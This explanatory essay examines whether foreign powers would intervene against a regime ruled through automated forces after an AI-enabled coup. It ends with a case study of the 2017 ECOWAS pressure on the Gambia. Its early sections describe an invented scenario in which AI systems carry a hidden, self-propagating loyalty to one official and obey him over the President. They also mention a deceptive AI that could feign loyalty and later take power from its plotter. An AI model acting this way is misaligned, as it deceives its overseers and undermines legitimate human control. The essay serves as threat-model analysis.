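# Foreign intervention and deterrence against a regime ruled through automated forces

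## What is a regime ruled through automated forces, and why might outsiders decide its fate?

An automated regime is a state that one person or a tiny group rules through automated forces. These are the drones, robots and sensors, and the AI that directs them, that do the work soldiers and police do now. The state could be any size, from an island to a great power. Such a regime might start with an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group illegitimately seizes a state by relying on advanced AI instead of human supporters. It might also start with a sitting dictator who replaces the army and the police with machines, one unit at a time.

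No automated regime has ever existed, so any claim about how other countries would treat one is extrapolated from how countries have treated coups and dictators, from what automated weapons have done in recent wars, and from wargames and theories of coercion. How well these comparisons apply depends on what would be new about such a ruler. The main difference would be how few people the ruler needs. Rulers have always depended on a great many people, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could end that dependence.

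### Why rulers need other people

Political scientists call a dictatorship personalist when one person, rather than a party or army, makes the main decisions. Even then, other people carry them out. In an April 2025 interview with Tom Davidson for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin gave the example of Vladimir Putin, who cannot collect the taxes or hold the army's guns himself.

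Soldiers matter most. In AXRP's *46* (2025), an episode of a podcast on AI risk, Davidson explains why with a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. On Singh's account, plotters win a coup by persuading the army that they have already won. Soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath among comrades and to end up on the winning side, so each officer tries to guess what the others will do. The plotters take a radio station, announce that the senior generals are with them, occupy a few well-known buildings and wait. If nobody contradicts them, the other officers go along and the coup succeeds.

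A tenth of an army can take over even when most of the other soldiers would prefer the old government, as long as they don't know that the others feel the same way. Some coups have needed far less than a tenth. Davidson et al. report that about 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

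Soldiers can also refuse orders. Several South Korean commanders did so during a constitutional crisis in 2024, and that probably prevented something worse, according to *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a 2026 post from Forethought, the research group where Davidson works.

Rulers also depend on people who don't carry weapons. Davidson told AXRP that after one military coup in Ghana, so much of society was unhappy with how the soldiers governed that the soldiers ended up handing power back to a more democratic government. They still had the weapons, but they could not get people to run the country for them. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Whoever is in charge has to convince a workforce of that size that its work is at least acceptable.

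### What AI would change

Davidson and colleagues have in mind AI systems that beat the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, together with robots that can do whatever a soldier or manual worker does. A developer could train these machines to be loyal, whereas a ruler has to win and keep the loyalty of human subordinates.

The simplest way for such a regime to arise is for military robots to obey the head of state because he is the commander-in-chief and nobody insisted on a stricter rule. A developer could also build a hidden loyalty into the AI that security tests miss, and have each generation pass it on to the next one it designs. Or a few people could keep the strongest AI to themselves and use it to hack an army's existing machines or build a new force in secret.

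One of their invented scenarios combines several of these. In 2030 the US government puts all frontier AI development into a single project under a Dr Nathan Reeves. Reeves gradually replaces the project's researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. On the advice of an AI that only he can consult, he has them plant a secret loyalty to himself in every later system, and no outside body has AI good enough to detect it. The military then deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that all have this secret loyalty. When the President tries to escalate a confrontation with another country, Reeves sends combat robots to surround the White House. The generals discover that they cannot override the machines, and Reeves declares himself head of state. The scenario ends there and does not describe what the other country does next.

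The new ruler would find it easier to hold on to power than the soldiers in Ghana did. Davidson and colleagues argue that strikes and civil disobedience lose their effect if AI can do the strikers' jobs. The ruler could eventually replace even the allies who helped in the coup with AI.

Davidson told 80,000 Hours that if only the army were automated, a coup would still cause uproar and the country would still come to a standstill. A ruler in that position would no longer fear a mutiny but would still need power engineers, dockers and tax officials. This kind of regime is more likely to appear first, because control of an army is enough to take over a state. Foreign governments would have more leverage over it than over a ruler who did not need human workers or soldiers.

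The machines also have to obey. Davidson and colleagues say a plotter might mistake a deceptive AI for a loyal one, in which case the coup could succeed and the AI could later take power from the plotter.

Armies in late 2026 are far from this. People still give the orders and carry out most of them, with AI as an aid. Forethought cites reports that the US military used Anthropic's model Claude in the raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and to help choose targets in Iran. In the United States, only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the government could rescind it at any time. No specific rules cover general-purpose AI in the military. In April 2025, Davidson and his co-authors wrote that AI would need abilities far beyond those it had then before it notably raised the risk of coups. Armies can now get more capable software than existed then, but no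 robot can yet replace an infantryman or a police officer at every task.

### Why the outside world matters

A ruler who needs no soldiers, officials or workers has little to fear from them. Other countries are a different matter.

The classic treatment of how AI might make a regime permanent is *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022). It examines how artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do all relevant tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any person, would affect how long institutions last. The paper first reviews what has brought down states in the past, starting with foreign intervention. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because Germany lost a war. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their native allies invaded it. Foreigners can also unsettle a regime without fighting. The paper cites the economist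 Bryan Caplan's argument that party members in the Soviet Union lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier.

The other threats on their list are the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion from within. AI can help a ruler counter each of them. AI systems do not age, and a ruler can store copies of them in many places. A coalition that is already dominant need not fear that a new technology will let a weak rival overtake it. Without a human army, no rebellion can depend on soldiers changing sides or standing aside, and rebellions by everyone else fail if the gap in power is wide enough.

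They answer the problem of foreign intervention differently, pointing out that it would stop mattering if the world were highly unified, for instance under a world government. They can fairly assume this because they want to show only that near-permanent rule is feasible. Later, when they consider whether hostile actors could overthrow such an institution, they assume that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance. That leaves out the whole problem for someone who has just seized one of nearly two hundred countries, which is that other countries may be strong enough to intervene.

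Davidson and his co-authors come closer, though only in a footnote. They write that coup leaders who dominated the entire world could make their rule permanent. If the leaders controlled only one state, they add, outside actors could prevent this, though there might be permanent non-interference treaties. Neither work develops the point much further. It remains unclear which outside actors would intervene, with what forces, and what they would lose by doing so.

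Finnveden and colleagues describe how states could make such a treaty binding. States that disagree but are willing to compromise might jointly design AI systems to uphold the agreement, then give those systems the military means to enforce it. An obvious term to include would be a mutual promise not to interfere in one another's affairs. A country that signed might then be unable to respond to a later coup in a neighboring state.

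It also matters a great deal which state the plotters seize. Hadshar points out that no government today, not even the most powerful, makes all the important decisions in the world, so there may be a long path from seizing one to controlling everything. The path might be shorter from the country with the best AI. Davidson, talking to 80,000 Hours, borrowed a comparison from Carl Shulman: the British Empire went from 1% of world output in 1500 to 8% in 1900, helped by its lead in the Industrial Revolution, and the United States already has about 25%. A 25% share cannot grow eightfold, but if the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's grew by the same factor as Britain's did, the United States would end up with roughly three quarters of world output. Britain's rise took four centuries. An AI leader might need much less time, and the less it needs, the sooner its rivals would have to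 decide what to do.

When Wiblin asked Davidson whether other countries would intervene, Davidson said he found rescue from abroad one of the less convincing objections to his scenario. Even when soldiers take over a weak country with no nuclear weapons, he said, other governments object and impose sanctions but rarely restore democracy. Wiblin replied that an automated regime would give them a stronger motive to act, because they could see that it might never end. Davidson doubted this. He said that governments facing an ordinary coup are mostly thinking about the next decade anyway, and that they don't stay out because they expect the regime to pass. He agreed that a power grab in the United States would alarm everyone far more, but said it would also be far harder to reverse.

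That last point is strong. The appeal to past coups is weaker, because it mixes coups that outsiders could not reverse with coups that nobody tried very hard to reverse. As Wiblin said of a coup in Equatorial Guinea, people just don't care that much. A foreign power that did care could reverse a coup quickly. French troops put M'Ba back in office in Gabon within days, which Davidson and his co-authors leave out when they count his overthrow among the successful coups.

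### What outsiders can do, and how a regime might stop them

Foreign states have roughly three options. They can invade, which means sending in forces to take territory and replace the government, as the Allies did to Nazi Germany. They can strike, destroying or seizing particular targets without trying to hold ground. The raid on Maduro was a kind of strike that strategists call decapitation, which means capturing or killing a ruler to break or change a regime. Or they can coerce, using threats or limited force to make a government do something, such as give up power. Sanctioning a junta until it agrees to hold elections is a familiar example. These categories overlap. A bombing campaign is a series of strikes, and it is also coercion if the attacker has told the government what would make the bombing stop.

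The regime would try to deter outsiders by convincing them that intervening would probably fail or would bring them too much harm. The first approach is called deterrence by denial. A ruler might surround the capital with so many interceptors and armed drones that a foreign general expects to lose the landing force before it reaches the palace. The second approach, deterrence by punishment, is to threaten harm in return whether or not the attack succeeds. Nuclear weapons are the standard example, because an invader might win the war and still lose several cities.

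Deterrence by denial depends on how good the defences are, and it doesn't work against some kinds of pressure. Drones around a palace can't stop foreign governments from freezing the regime's bank accounts, for example. A ruler could threaten punishment in response to anything, including sanctions, but hardly anyone would believe a threat to destroy a city over a trade embargo.

Wiblin thought the threat of nuclear retaliation could strongly discourage other countries from intervening, and Davidson agreed. But Wiblin added that the threat would work only once the people seizing power controlled the nuclear chain of command. A group that had taken the capital but not the missile forces would need another way to keep foreign armies out.

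## Which foreign powers would have reason to intervene, and which would be able to?

Foreign governments rarely use force to reverse a coup. Two political scientists, Powell and Thyne (2011), compiled a widely used list of coups. They count any illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other elites inside the state to remove the sitting executive, and they call it a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* reports 491 attempts from their data, 245 of them successful, and *Leadership Transitions and Survival* dates the successes to between 1950 and 2024. Powell and Thyne have since tentatively added an attempt in Niger on August 29, 2026. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois uses a looser definition that includes attempts to overthrow any branch of government, and it counts 943 between 1945 and 2019.

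Powell and Thyne's dataset marks each coup only as a success or a failure, so it doesn't show how often foreigners reversed one. A coup counts as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. French troops restored M'Ba in Gabon within days, so that coup counts as a failure under this rule. The 1997 coup in Sierra Leone counts as a success, although Nigerian-led forces drove the junta out about nine months later.

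The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes*, a guide for US officials, gives Haiti in 1991 and Benin in 2025 as examples of reversed coups. It adds three "self-coups", in which a leader who took office legally tries to stay illegally: the Gambia in 2016–17, Peru in 2022 and Senegal in 2024. Peruvians and Senegalese dealt with theirs at home, but foreign force, or the threat of it, mattered in Haiti, Benin and the Gambia. Even twenty cases like these three since 1950 would be about 4% of all coup attempts.

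The low figure partly reflects which coups people attempt. Plotters succeed half the time because they tend to move only when they expect to win. Powell and Ben Hammou note in *The International Community, Coups, and Electoral 'Attaboys'* that plotters also consider how foreign governments are likely to react and what happened to the last group that tried. Many coups that foreigners would have crushed were therefore never attempted and are missing from the list.

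### What foreign governments usually do

The Council on Foreign Relations describes four approaches to a coup abroad. A government can wait and watch, work with the new rulers to influence what they do next, try to put the old leader back, or use the upheaval to push for a new political system. Restoring the old leader usually requires quick action and depends on how much support and control that leader still has. The Council advises talking to the plotters once they are secure.

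Regional organisations often react to coups, though mostly without soldiers. Hohlstein (2022), in *Between democratizing, stabilizing and protecting incumbents*, found that they act more decisively the more a coup damages democracy and threatens to destabilise the region. The study paired coup attempts from 1990 to 2019 with regional organisations, and the organisation responded in 3% of the 8,080 pairs. This rate is low partly because the country belonged to the organisation in only about 8% of the pairs. But even if every response came from an organisation the country belonged to, those organisations responded less than 40% of the time, and some responses were only statements. Military responses were associated with major violence and with countries that had been more democratic.

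Shannon, Thyne and colleagues (2015), in *The International Community's Reaction to Coups*, counted the signals that states and international organisations sent to countries after coups between 1950 and 2011. Coups against democracies and coups in wealthy states drew more signals. The researchers were surprised that oil-rich states and heavy traders did not necessarily get more attention, and concluded that outsiders react more from principle than from material interest.

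That conclusion fits statements better than invasions. Condemning a coup involves almost no effort or risk, so a government can do it on principle. The Center for American Progress' *Protecting Democracy International Responses* describes democracies that often condemned coups but then gave the ousted governments little practical support.

Still, foreign reactions short of war can matter. Thyne, Powell and colleagues (2018) found in *Even Generals Need Friends* that these reactions strongly affect how long leaders who took power in a coup stay in office, especially when a strong actor reacts. They also found tentative evidence that states had the most influence during the Cold War and international organisations afterwards.

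On this evidence, an AI-enabled coup in a rich democracy would provoke a loud reaction, but it is less clear whether the reaction would be strong. Hohlstein's models include a variable that seems to compare the size of the country's economy with the organisation's, and responses were weaker where the country's was relatively larger. About two thirds of the pairs in the main models also concern Africa. The models therefore provide some evidence about a takeover in a small state, but very little about one in the United States or China.

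### Reasons to intervene

Foreign governments seldom fear that an ordinary junta will grow powerful. The officers who took over Mali, for example, were not going to become a threat to France. An automated regime could build a large army even with a small population, because its ruler can manufacture soldiers. That would give rivals a reason to intervene that they lacked in nearly all of the 491 cases.

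Karl Mueller argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, so a state might attack to prevent a breakthrough that was never going to happen. Few governments could calculate with confidence how far fear of a rival's AI justifies a preventive war, one begun now because the attacker expects a stronger opponent later.

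Refugees and fighting that spreads across the border are more familiar reasons to intervene. Coups can turn into civil wars, and neighbours then have to deal with the people who flee. It is hard to say whether an automated regime would make this worse. If every armed machine obeys one person, the army can't split into two sides, and the takeover might be over in a day. But Davidson and colleagues warn that a ruler who no longer needs anyone's support could commit atrocities, and people would flee from those as well.

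Some governments would want to protect their interests in the country. The Council on Foreign Relations tells officials to check whether they could lose military bases, natural resources or technology. Shannon and colleagues' finding about oil suggests that resources alone don't usually produce a bigger reaction. A seized country with some of the world's largest data centres might be an exception, because a rival would worry both about losing access to them and about what the new ruler could do with them.

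Treaties can oblige states to act, especially in Africa. In 1997, Nigerian forces were fighting the Sierra Leone junta on behalf of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS). According to ACCORD, a South African conflict-resolution organisation, Robert Mugabe told an African summit at the time that governments were getting "tougher and tougher on coups". But when soldiers removed Mugabe in 2017, no neighbour sent troops to restore him.

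Rulers may join such arrangements partly to protect themselves. Cottiero (2020) set out to test whether leaders who both face a high risk of a coup and abuse human rights are the most likely to send troops and police to help fellow members of regional organisations. The idea is that they help others as insurance for themselves. A ruler with obedient machines would need this insurance less. Many rich democracies have no equivalent arrangement. NATO's members, for example, promise to defend one another against armed attack, but not to reverse a coup.

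Governments also worry that a successful coup will encourage others. In 2022 the chairman of ECOWAS, Ghana's president Nana Akufo-Addo, called coups "contagious", according to the Africa Defense Forum's *Why Are Military Coups Returning to Africa* (2023). Researchers still disagree about whether they are. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Combating Coups d'Etat in Africa, 1950–2014* attributes much of the long decline in African coups over that period to penalties imposed by regional organisations, and suggests that these penalties deterred further coups.

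An AI-enabled coup would give other governments more reason to worry about imitation than a coup by disgruntled officers would, because plotters elsewhere might be able to copy the software or buy the same robots with the same flawed chain of command. But governments could respond by checking their own systems, which is much cheaper than a war.

### Reasons to leave the regime alone

War is expensive, and nobody would know beforehand how well an automated army fights. An intervening government would also give up whatever it hoped to get from the new ruler. The Council on Foreign Relations lists military bases, permission to fly over the country, shared intelligence and arms sales among the things Washington can keep only by working with whoever is in charge. US law bars direct aid to a government after a military coup against an elected leader, but officials can waive the ban for national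 security reasons.

Trade would be a stronger reason not to intervene if the seized country were a leader in AI. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson describes American AI systems telling German workers how to build better robots in German factories, with large gains for both countries. If a coup then took place in the United States, the German government would have to decide whether to give up the fastest growth in Germany's history to punish the new ruler.

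Other governments might also be too busy to intervene. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to cause job losses and sharper competition between states, and they think such upheaval makes coups more likely. Other countries would be going through the same upheaval, and a government facing mass unemployment and a tense border would have few troops to spare for a distant intervention.

Finally, some governments would see a chance to gain influence over the regime. Siegle argues that coup leaders crave recognition from abroad because they lack legitimacy at home, and that this gives foreign autocrats leverage over them. Siegle's example is Mali, where the junta considered inviting in Russian mercenaries. A ruler with automated forces might care less about legitimacy, since the machines would obey either way. But the ruler would still need parts, repairs and new software, and a foreign government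 could supply these in return for a naval base or a vote at the United Nations.

### How a patron can block intervention

A government that accepts this bargain becomes a patron, a stronger foreign state that protects the regime. It can make intervention much harder without fighting. If it stations even a few hundred of its own soldiers around the presidential palace, an attacker can't bomb the palace without killing them and risking a war with the patron. If it has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, it can veto a resolution authorising force.

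A foreign backer can replace support that other countries withdraw. Russia and China, for example, can offer a junta weapons and money when the United States cuts off its own. The Council on Foreign Relations says that juntas now play competing foreign partners against one another, so the old American methods work less well. Military help for one side may lead an adversary to help the other, turning a coup into a larger war.

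Patrons can lose interest, however. Many African governments lost their patrons when the Cold War ended, and ACCORD describes a spike in coup attempts in the following years. An automated regime could survive losing a patron's money more easily than most regimes, because it has fewer people to pay, but losing the patron's engineers might be worse.

### Who could act against a small state or a middle power

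Whether a foreign power could intervene depends heavily on which state the plotters have seized. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, sorts countries into three groups: the United States and China, which build the most important AI models; developed countries that use AI heavily; and everyone else.

Suppose first that the plotters seize a small country with no frontier AI of its own, and run commercial drones and ground robots on models that anyone can download. A large neighbour, a regional force built around one strong army, or a great power with aircraft in range could probably defeat them. Sanctions might make an invasion unnecessary if the regime imports most of its parts. The main question is whether anyone would bother to intervene, as Wiblin's remark about Equatorial Guinea suggests.

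Automation would take away an advantage that foreign powers often have. After an ordinary coup, some units may still be loyal to the old president, and a foreign army can fight alongside them. Machines that obey only the new ruler won't change sides, so the foreign army would have to provide the whole force itself.

A small country could be far more dangerous if it somehow had the best AI. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a reader argued that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else with a head start of years, or perhaps only months, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. If that is right, other countries could not safely ignore a regime just because its territory was small. But a small territory would make the regime easier to attack in the early months, since it would have few places to put its factories.

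A middle power that has bought its automated forces from abroad is harder to invade because it has more territory and more machines, and its neighbours may have no stronger AI than it does. But the country that sold the systems might not have to invade, because it could stop software updates, refuse to send spare parts, or shut down anything that runs on its own servers.

A foreign supplier would also know the machines' weaknesses. Davidson and colleagues point out that if AI from one project designs most of an army's systems, those systems may share flaws, so someone who finds a few of them could disable or take over much of the force. They are describing a domestic plotter, but a foreign supplier could do the same.

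More countries may soon be in this position. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a policy of "establishing global supremacy through technology exports". If the policy succeeds, Washington will have leverage over many governments. If one of them then falls to a coup, Washington will have to choose between using that leverage and keeping a customer. The new ruler could weaken a supplier's leverage by buying from both the United States and China, or by running models on computers inside the country.

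### A coup in the state that leads in AI

The hardest case is a coup in the leading AI state. The argument that nobody could intervene starts from how fast that state's lead might grow. Davidson and colleagues cite Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research, better software alone produces as much progress as three recent years did. They compare this to the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. In that case, a rival four months behind could face an opponent a generation ahead.

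The leader could use such an advantage to stop other countries from building powerful AI, or to develop weapons that change the military balance as much as nuclear weapons did. It could also simply grow faster. Once machines can do all the work, a country can spend its output on more machines, which produce more output, so that growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Davidson's essay on outgrowing the world models this with the equation

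Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose country A starts with twice the output of country B. At the moment when the equation sends A's output to infinity, B's has only doubled. No real economy becomes infinite, of course, but A pulls ahead well before that point. Halfway there, it already produces three times as much as B.

The equation assumes that countries never trade with or copy each other, but Davidson also considers what happens if they do. If the other countries trade among themselves, they grow as one bloc, and the leader can outgrow them only if it starts with more than half of world output. Copying is a bigger obstacle, because the leader would have to keep its discoveries from spies, hackers, and anyone who buys one of its robots and takes it apart. It would also have to stop its own companies from making profitable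 sales. Davidson doubts that the United States as it is now would manage this, but thinks that a small group that had seized power might, because it could have obedient AI run the government and block the sales.

He leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force. Sytsma (2026) comes closer in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, by asking when a follower can still respond to a leader. Sytsma models two economies and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. In thousands of simulations with different assumptions, the gap sometimes closed as technology spread, and sometimes a modest lead grew into extreme dominance.

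The follower did much better by acting while the gap was small. Acting late could still help if the leader was ahead because it used AI more widely and reinvested the profits, but it generally did little once AI was rapidly improving itself. The model leaves out armies, and it assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly and does what its owners want. It supports the idea that rivals would have limited time to respond, but gives no estimate of how long.

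There are good reasons to think the leader would be less secure than this. Its closest rival is not far behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* reports that about 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations, against 32% for American ones. Earlier technological leads, including Britain's in machinery and America's in semiconductors, also eroded as others caught up, according to a summary of the RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage*.

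Another is that better software alone doesn't give a ruler better weapons. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of an AI that has a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, where somebody still has to build the factories, produce the drones and work out how to use them in battle. Davidson's four-month estimate covers only software. While the new ruler was turning better software into weapons, rivals would still have the missiles, submarines and hackers they had before the coup.

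The most important disagreement here is probably about how long rivals would have to respond. Davidson and colleagues think AI could do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and that robots could then build the weapons without human workers. Fearon expects the practical problems to remain hard to solve. If he is right, rivals might have years.

Fearon's main argument is that nuclear weapons would still deter an invasion even if the attacker had swarms of AI-controlled drones. To escape retaliation, the attacker would need to destroy every weapon at once or stop nearly all of them from arriving, and it could never test either plan properly. North Korea has about 7% as many people as the United States, yet its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. Nuclear deterrence is a strong reason to doubt that the new ruler of a leading AI state could conquer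 China or Russia. It also protects that ruler once the plotters control their own country's arsenal.

Rivals could seriously damage the regime without invading, by cutting off supplies it needs to make advanced chips. No country can currently make these chips alone, and Davidson notes that the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch firm ASML knows about making the machines that print them. A cut-off would hurt most at the start, before the regime had built replacements. Davidson thinks an economy growing fast enough might recover within weeks.

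The countries most able to hurt the ruler may not want to restore the old government. If the coup took place in the United States, its allies would have the most reason to want an elected president back, but many of their armed forces depend on American weapons and software. China and Russia would be better placed to fight back, but they might settle for a promise that the new ruler would leave them alone.

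## Why did the threat of invasion work in the Gambia in 2017?

In January 2017 a group of West African governments drove the Gambia's dictator, Yahya Jammeh, from office by preparing to invade. He had lost an election and refused to leave, which is why the Council on Foreign Relations lists the case as a self-coup. The case is well documented and helps us judge how far a threat of invasion depends on the defenders being human. However, the Gambia, with fewer than two million people, is too small for us to infer how rivals would treat a coup in a leading AI state.

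### How Jammeh lost power

Jammeh seized power as a young officer in 1994 and then won four elections that generally fell short of international standards. On 1 December 2016 he lost the fifth to Adama Barrow, who had the backing of most opposition parties. Hartmann (2017), in *ECOWAS and the Restoration of Democracy in The Gambia*, gives the result as 43.3% to 39.6%, with a third candidate taking the rest. Jammeh conceded on television, congratulated Barrow and said he would return to his farm.

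On 9 December Jammeh changed his mind. The electoral commission had corrected its count on 5 December, and although Barrow was still the winner, Jammeh cited irregularities and demanded a new election. According to Hartmann, many observers suspected another motive. On 7 December a leading figure in Barrow's coalition had announced in the *Guardian* that the new government would stop Jammeh from leaving the country and prosecute him within a year. Soldiers appeared on the streets of Banjul, the capital, on 10 December and occupied the electoral commission's offices on 13 December.

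ECOWAS sent mediators before it sent troops. The presidents of Liberia, Nigeria, Ghana and Sierra Leone flew to Banjul on 13 December. Odigie, who worked on mediation for ECOWAS, writes in *In Defense of Democracy* (2017) that Jammeh rejected their offer of asylum. Jammeh insisted on a new vote, or at least on foreign judges to hear his petition, since he had sacked his own Supreme Court. But the mediators had no authority to offer him a share of power. ECOWAS leaders had told them to get Barrow into office on 19 January, and on 17 December the leaders announced they would take "all necessary measures" to enforce the result, a diplomatic phrase for military force. Envoys from the King of Morocco offered Jammeh a "golden retirement". On 13 January he turned down asylum again.

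On 17 January Jammeh declared a state of emergency, and ECOWAS gave him an ultimatum to leave by the end of his term. The next day troops from Senegal, Nigeria, Ghana, Mali and Togo moved towards the border. Nigeria helped blockade the coast and flew patrols over Banjul. On the afternoon of 19 January Barrow took the oath of office at the Gambian embassy in Dakar, Senegal, and appealed for international help. ECOWAS had assembled a force of about 7,000, and its first units crossed the border that evening. Cocks and Farge (2017) reported in *West African military halt Gambia operation, issue Jammeh deadline* that the troops soon stopped so that regional leaders could try once more to persuade Jammeh to leave.

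The presidents of Guinea and Mauritania persuaded Jammeh to give in on 20 January. He flew out the next day and ended up in Equatorial Guinea. ECOWAS, the African Union and the UN jointly promised to protect him and not to seize his lawful property. Hartmann puts the value of what Jammeh took at $11.4 million, including a fleet of luxury cars.

The title of the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Conflict Averted Without Anyone Firing a Shot* (2017) is very nearly accurate, though Hartmann mentions sporadic fighting between Senegalese troops and rebels from Casamance, a region of southern Senegal whose separatists Jammeh had supported. The crisis still drove about 45,000 people, most of them women and children, to flee to Senegal.

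### Why ECOWAS could make a believable threat

Paul Williams, a scholar of African peace operations, lists several causes in the Global Observatory's *A New African Model of Coercion?* (2017), and Hartmann gives a shorter, overlapping list. Both stress that nobody outside the country doubted who had won the election. ECOWAS, the African Union and the UN endorsed the result on the day Jammeh conceded, and Williams calls the televised concession a significant error. Gambian protesters and civic groups had also kept the country in the news during a year when foreign governments faced many other crises.

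Jammeh had few allies abroad. He claimed to cure HIV with herbs, and other presidents found him embarrassing. Senegal had wanted him gone for years because of the conflict in Casamance. Most of the leaders who tried to persuade him to leave had come to office by beating an incumbent, so they could condemn him without hypocrisy. Hartmann calculates that the other heads of state in ECOWAS had been in office for an average of 5.7 years, against 19.5 years in the equivalent organisation for Central Africa. No patron outside Africa stepped in to protect Jammeh either.

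Jammeh's army was small. Williams found estimates of about 800 to 1,000 and adds that some 350 Gambian soldiers were abroad on UN peacekeeping missions. Hartmann says about 1,200. The Gulf Times' *Gambia army chief abandons Jammeh* gives a range of 800 to 2,500. Even by the highest estimate, the ECOWAS force was nearly three times as large, and it had tanks and warplanes. ECOWAS planners worried more about the presidential guard and the mercenaries Jammeh was said to have hired, because they knew less about them.

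Geography also helped. The Gambia is a strip of land along a river, with Senegal on every side except the coast, so the troops could drive in. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Lessons from Gambia on Effective Regional Security Cooperation* adds that the countries involved had often trained together, and that they didn't have to wait for outside money because they covered their own costs.

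ECOWAS had so many conditions in its favour that we can't tell from this one success which were necessary. Hartmann compares the Gambia with Côte d'Ivoire, where President Laurent Gbagbo also lost an election in 2010 and refused to leave. ECOWAS threatened him with force too, but the threat failed, and French and UN forces did most of the fighting that removed him. ECOWAS already had its protocol on defending democracy by then, so the legal mandate that Hartmann lists among the causes of success in the Gambia can't explain why the threat worked there and not in Côte d'Ivoire.

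The armies and the politics were different, however. Gbagbo had well-trained troops with militias behind them and a decade's experience of conflict, and Nigeria did not want to risk its soldiers' lives against them. He had allies in Angola and South Africa, and Ghana refused to join an invasion. He also announced that several hundred thousand West African immigrants in his country would be an invasion's first victims, a form of deterrence by punishment that required no advanced weapons.

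### When the soldiers stopped backing Jammeh

The Gambian army chief, General Ousman Badjie, changed sides several times. On 2 December, after Jammeh conceded, Badjie said on state television that all the security forces supported Barrow, and two days later he telephoned Barrow to pledge his loyalty, according to The Point's *Army chief pledges loyalty to President-elect Barrow* (2016). By mid-December, Jammeh had reversed his concession and Badjie was telling mediators that Jammeh was still his boss. On 4 January, a pro-government newspaper printed Badjie's message assuring Jammeh of the army's "unflinching loyalty and support" (AFP, 2017).

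Two weeks later foreign troops were massing on the border. On the evening of 18 January, Badjie told people in a tourist district near Banjul that he would not fight. Africanews' *We are not going to involve ourselves in any fight* (2017) quotes him as refusing to send his soldiers into "a stupid fight" and adding, "I love my men." He raised his hands to show how he would greet the Senegalese. The next evening he danced in the street with Barrow's supporters, according to the BBC's *Gambian army chief joins in President Barrow celebrations*. On 20 January he recognised Barrow as commander-in-chief and told Reuters that his men would welcome the foreign troops with flowers and "make them a cup of tea".

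Other officers took bigger risks. *Gambian Security Forces Take a Gamble* (2017), an opinion article published in Fair Observer a week after the crisis, reported that the commanders of the army's two infantry battalions pulled their men off the streets when Jammeh's term ended and joined the ECOWAS force. Its author is very hostile to Badjie, but Birchinger, Jaw and colleagues confirm in *“Siding with the People” or “Occupying Force”?* (2023) that a small Gambian contingent crossed the border with the foreign troops.

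The Point's *Navy officer escapes arrest after refusing to fight Ecowas troops* (2017) reports a navy lieutenant, Ebrima Jallow, as saying that his superiors ordered him to fight and that he fled with his family before soldiers came to arrest him. If his account is true, some senior officers were preparing for battle at about the time Badjie was promising not to fight. Jammeh's guards had also been detaining officers suspected of favouring Barrow, so refusing an order was dangerous until it was clear who would win.

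The defections alone probably did not force Jammeh out, although a former army captain credited them with doing so. Jammeh stayed for almost three days after Badjie said he wouldn't fight, and left only after troops had entered the country and mediators had offered him a way out. In December, when no foreign army was nearby, the soldiers had occupied the electoral commission for him, so they did not refuse on principle from the start.

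ECOWAS's threat seems to be much of the reason the Gambian army refused to fight, and that refusal made the threat much easier to carry out. This fits Singh's theory of coups, in which each officer tries to guess what the others will do. In January 2017 every Gambian officer could see that a larger army was at the border, that the whole region recognised a rival president and that Jammeh's term expired on a set date. Hartmann sees little doubt that the Gambian army would have lost a battle, so the refusal better explains why there was almost no bloodshed than why Jammeh lost.

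Soldiers who would not die for Jammeh were not necessarily loyal to Barrow. DW's *Gambia's army chief sacked* (2017) reports that Barrow dismissed Badjie and ten other senior officers in late February. He also asked the foreign troops to stay. The Oman Observer's *W Africa to scale back military in Gambia* (2017) reports that their commander announced a "progressive reduction" on 27 January. Within weeks only a few hundred remained, but ECOWAS kept renewing their mandate, including in December 2022.

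Some Gambians told Birchinger and colleagues that they feared a coup if the troops withdrew. More thought the force had stayed too long, and many suspected the Senegalese contingent of serving Senegal's interests. In Afrobarometer surveys, the share of Gambians who wanted the force to leave rose from 28% in 2018 to 78% in 2021.

### Was the intervention legal?

The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. *More Stick and Less Carrot* (Niyo, 2025) sets out two exceptions, for force authorised by the Security Council and for self-defence against an armed attack. Article 53 requires regional organisations to have the Council's authorisation before they take enforcement action. The Charter contains no right to invade a country to install the winner of an election. But a government can agree to foreign troops on its territory, and if they use force at its request,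 lawyers call this intervention by invitation.

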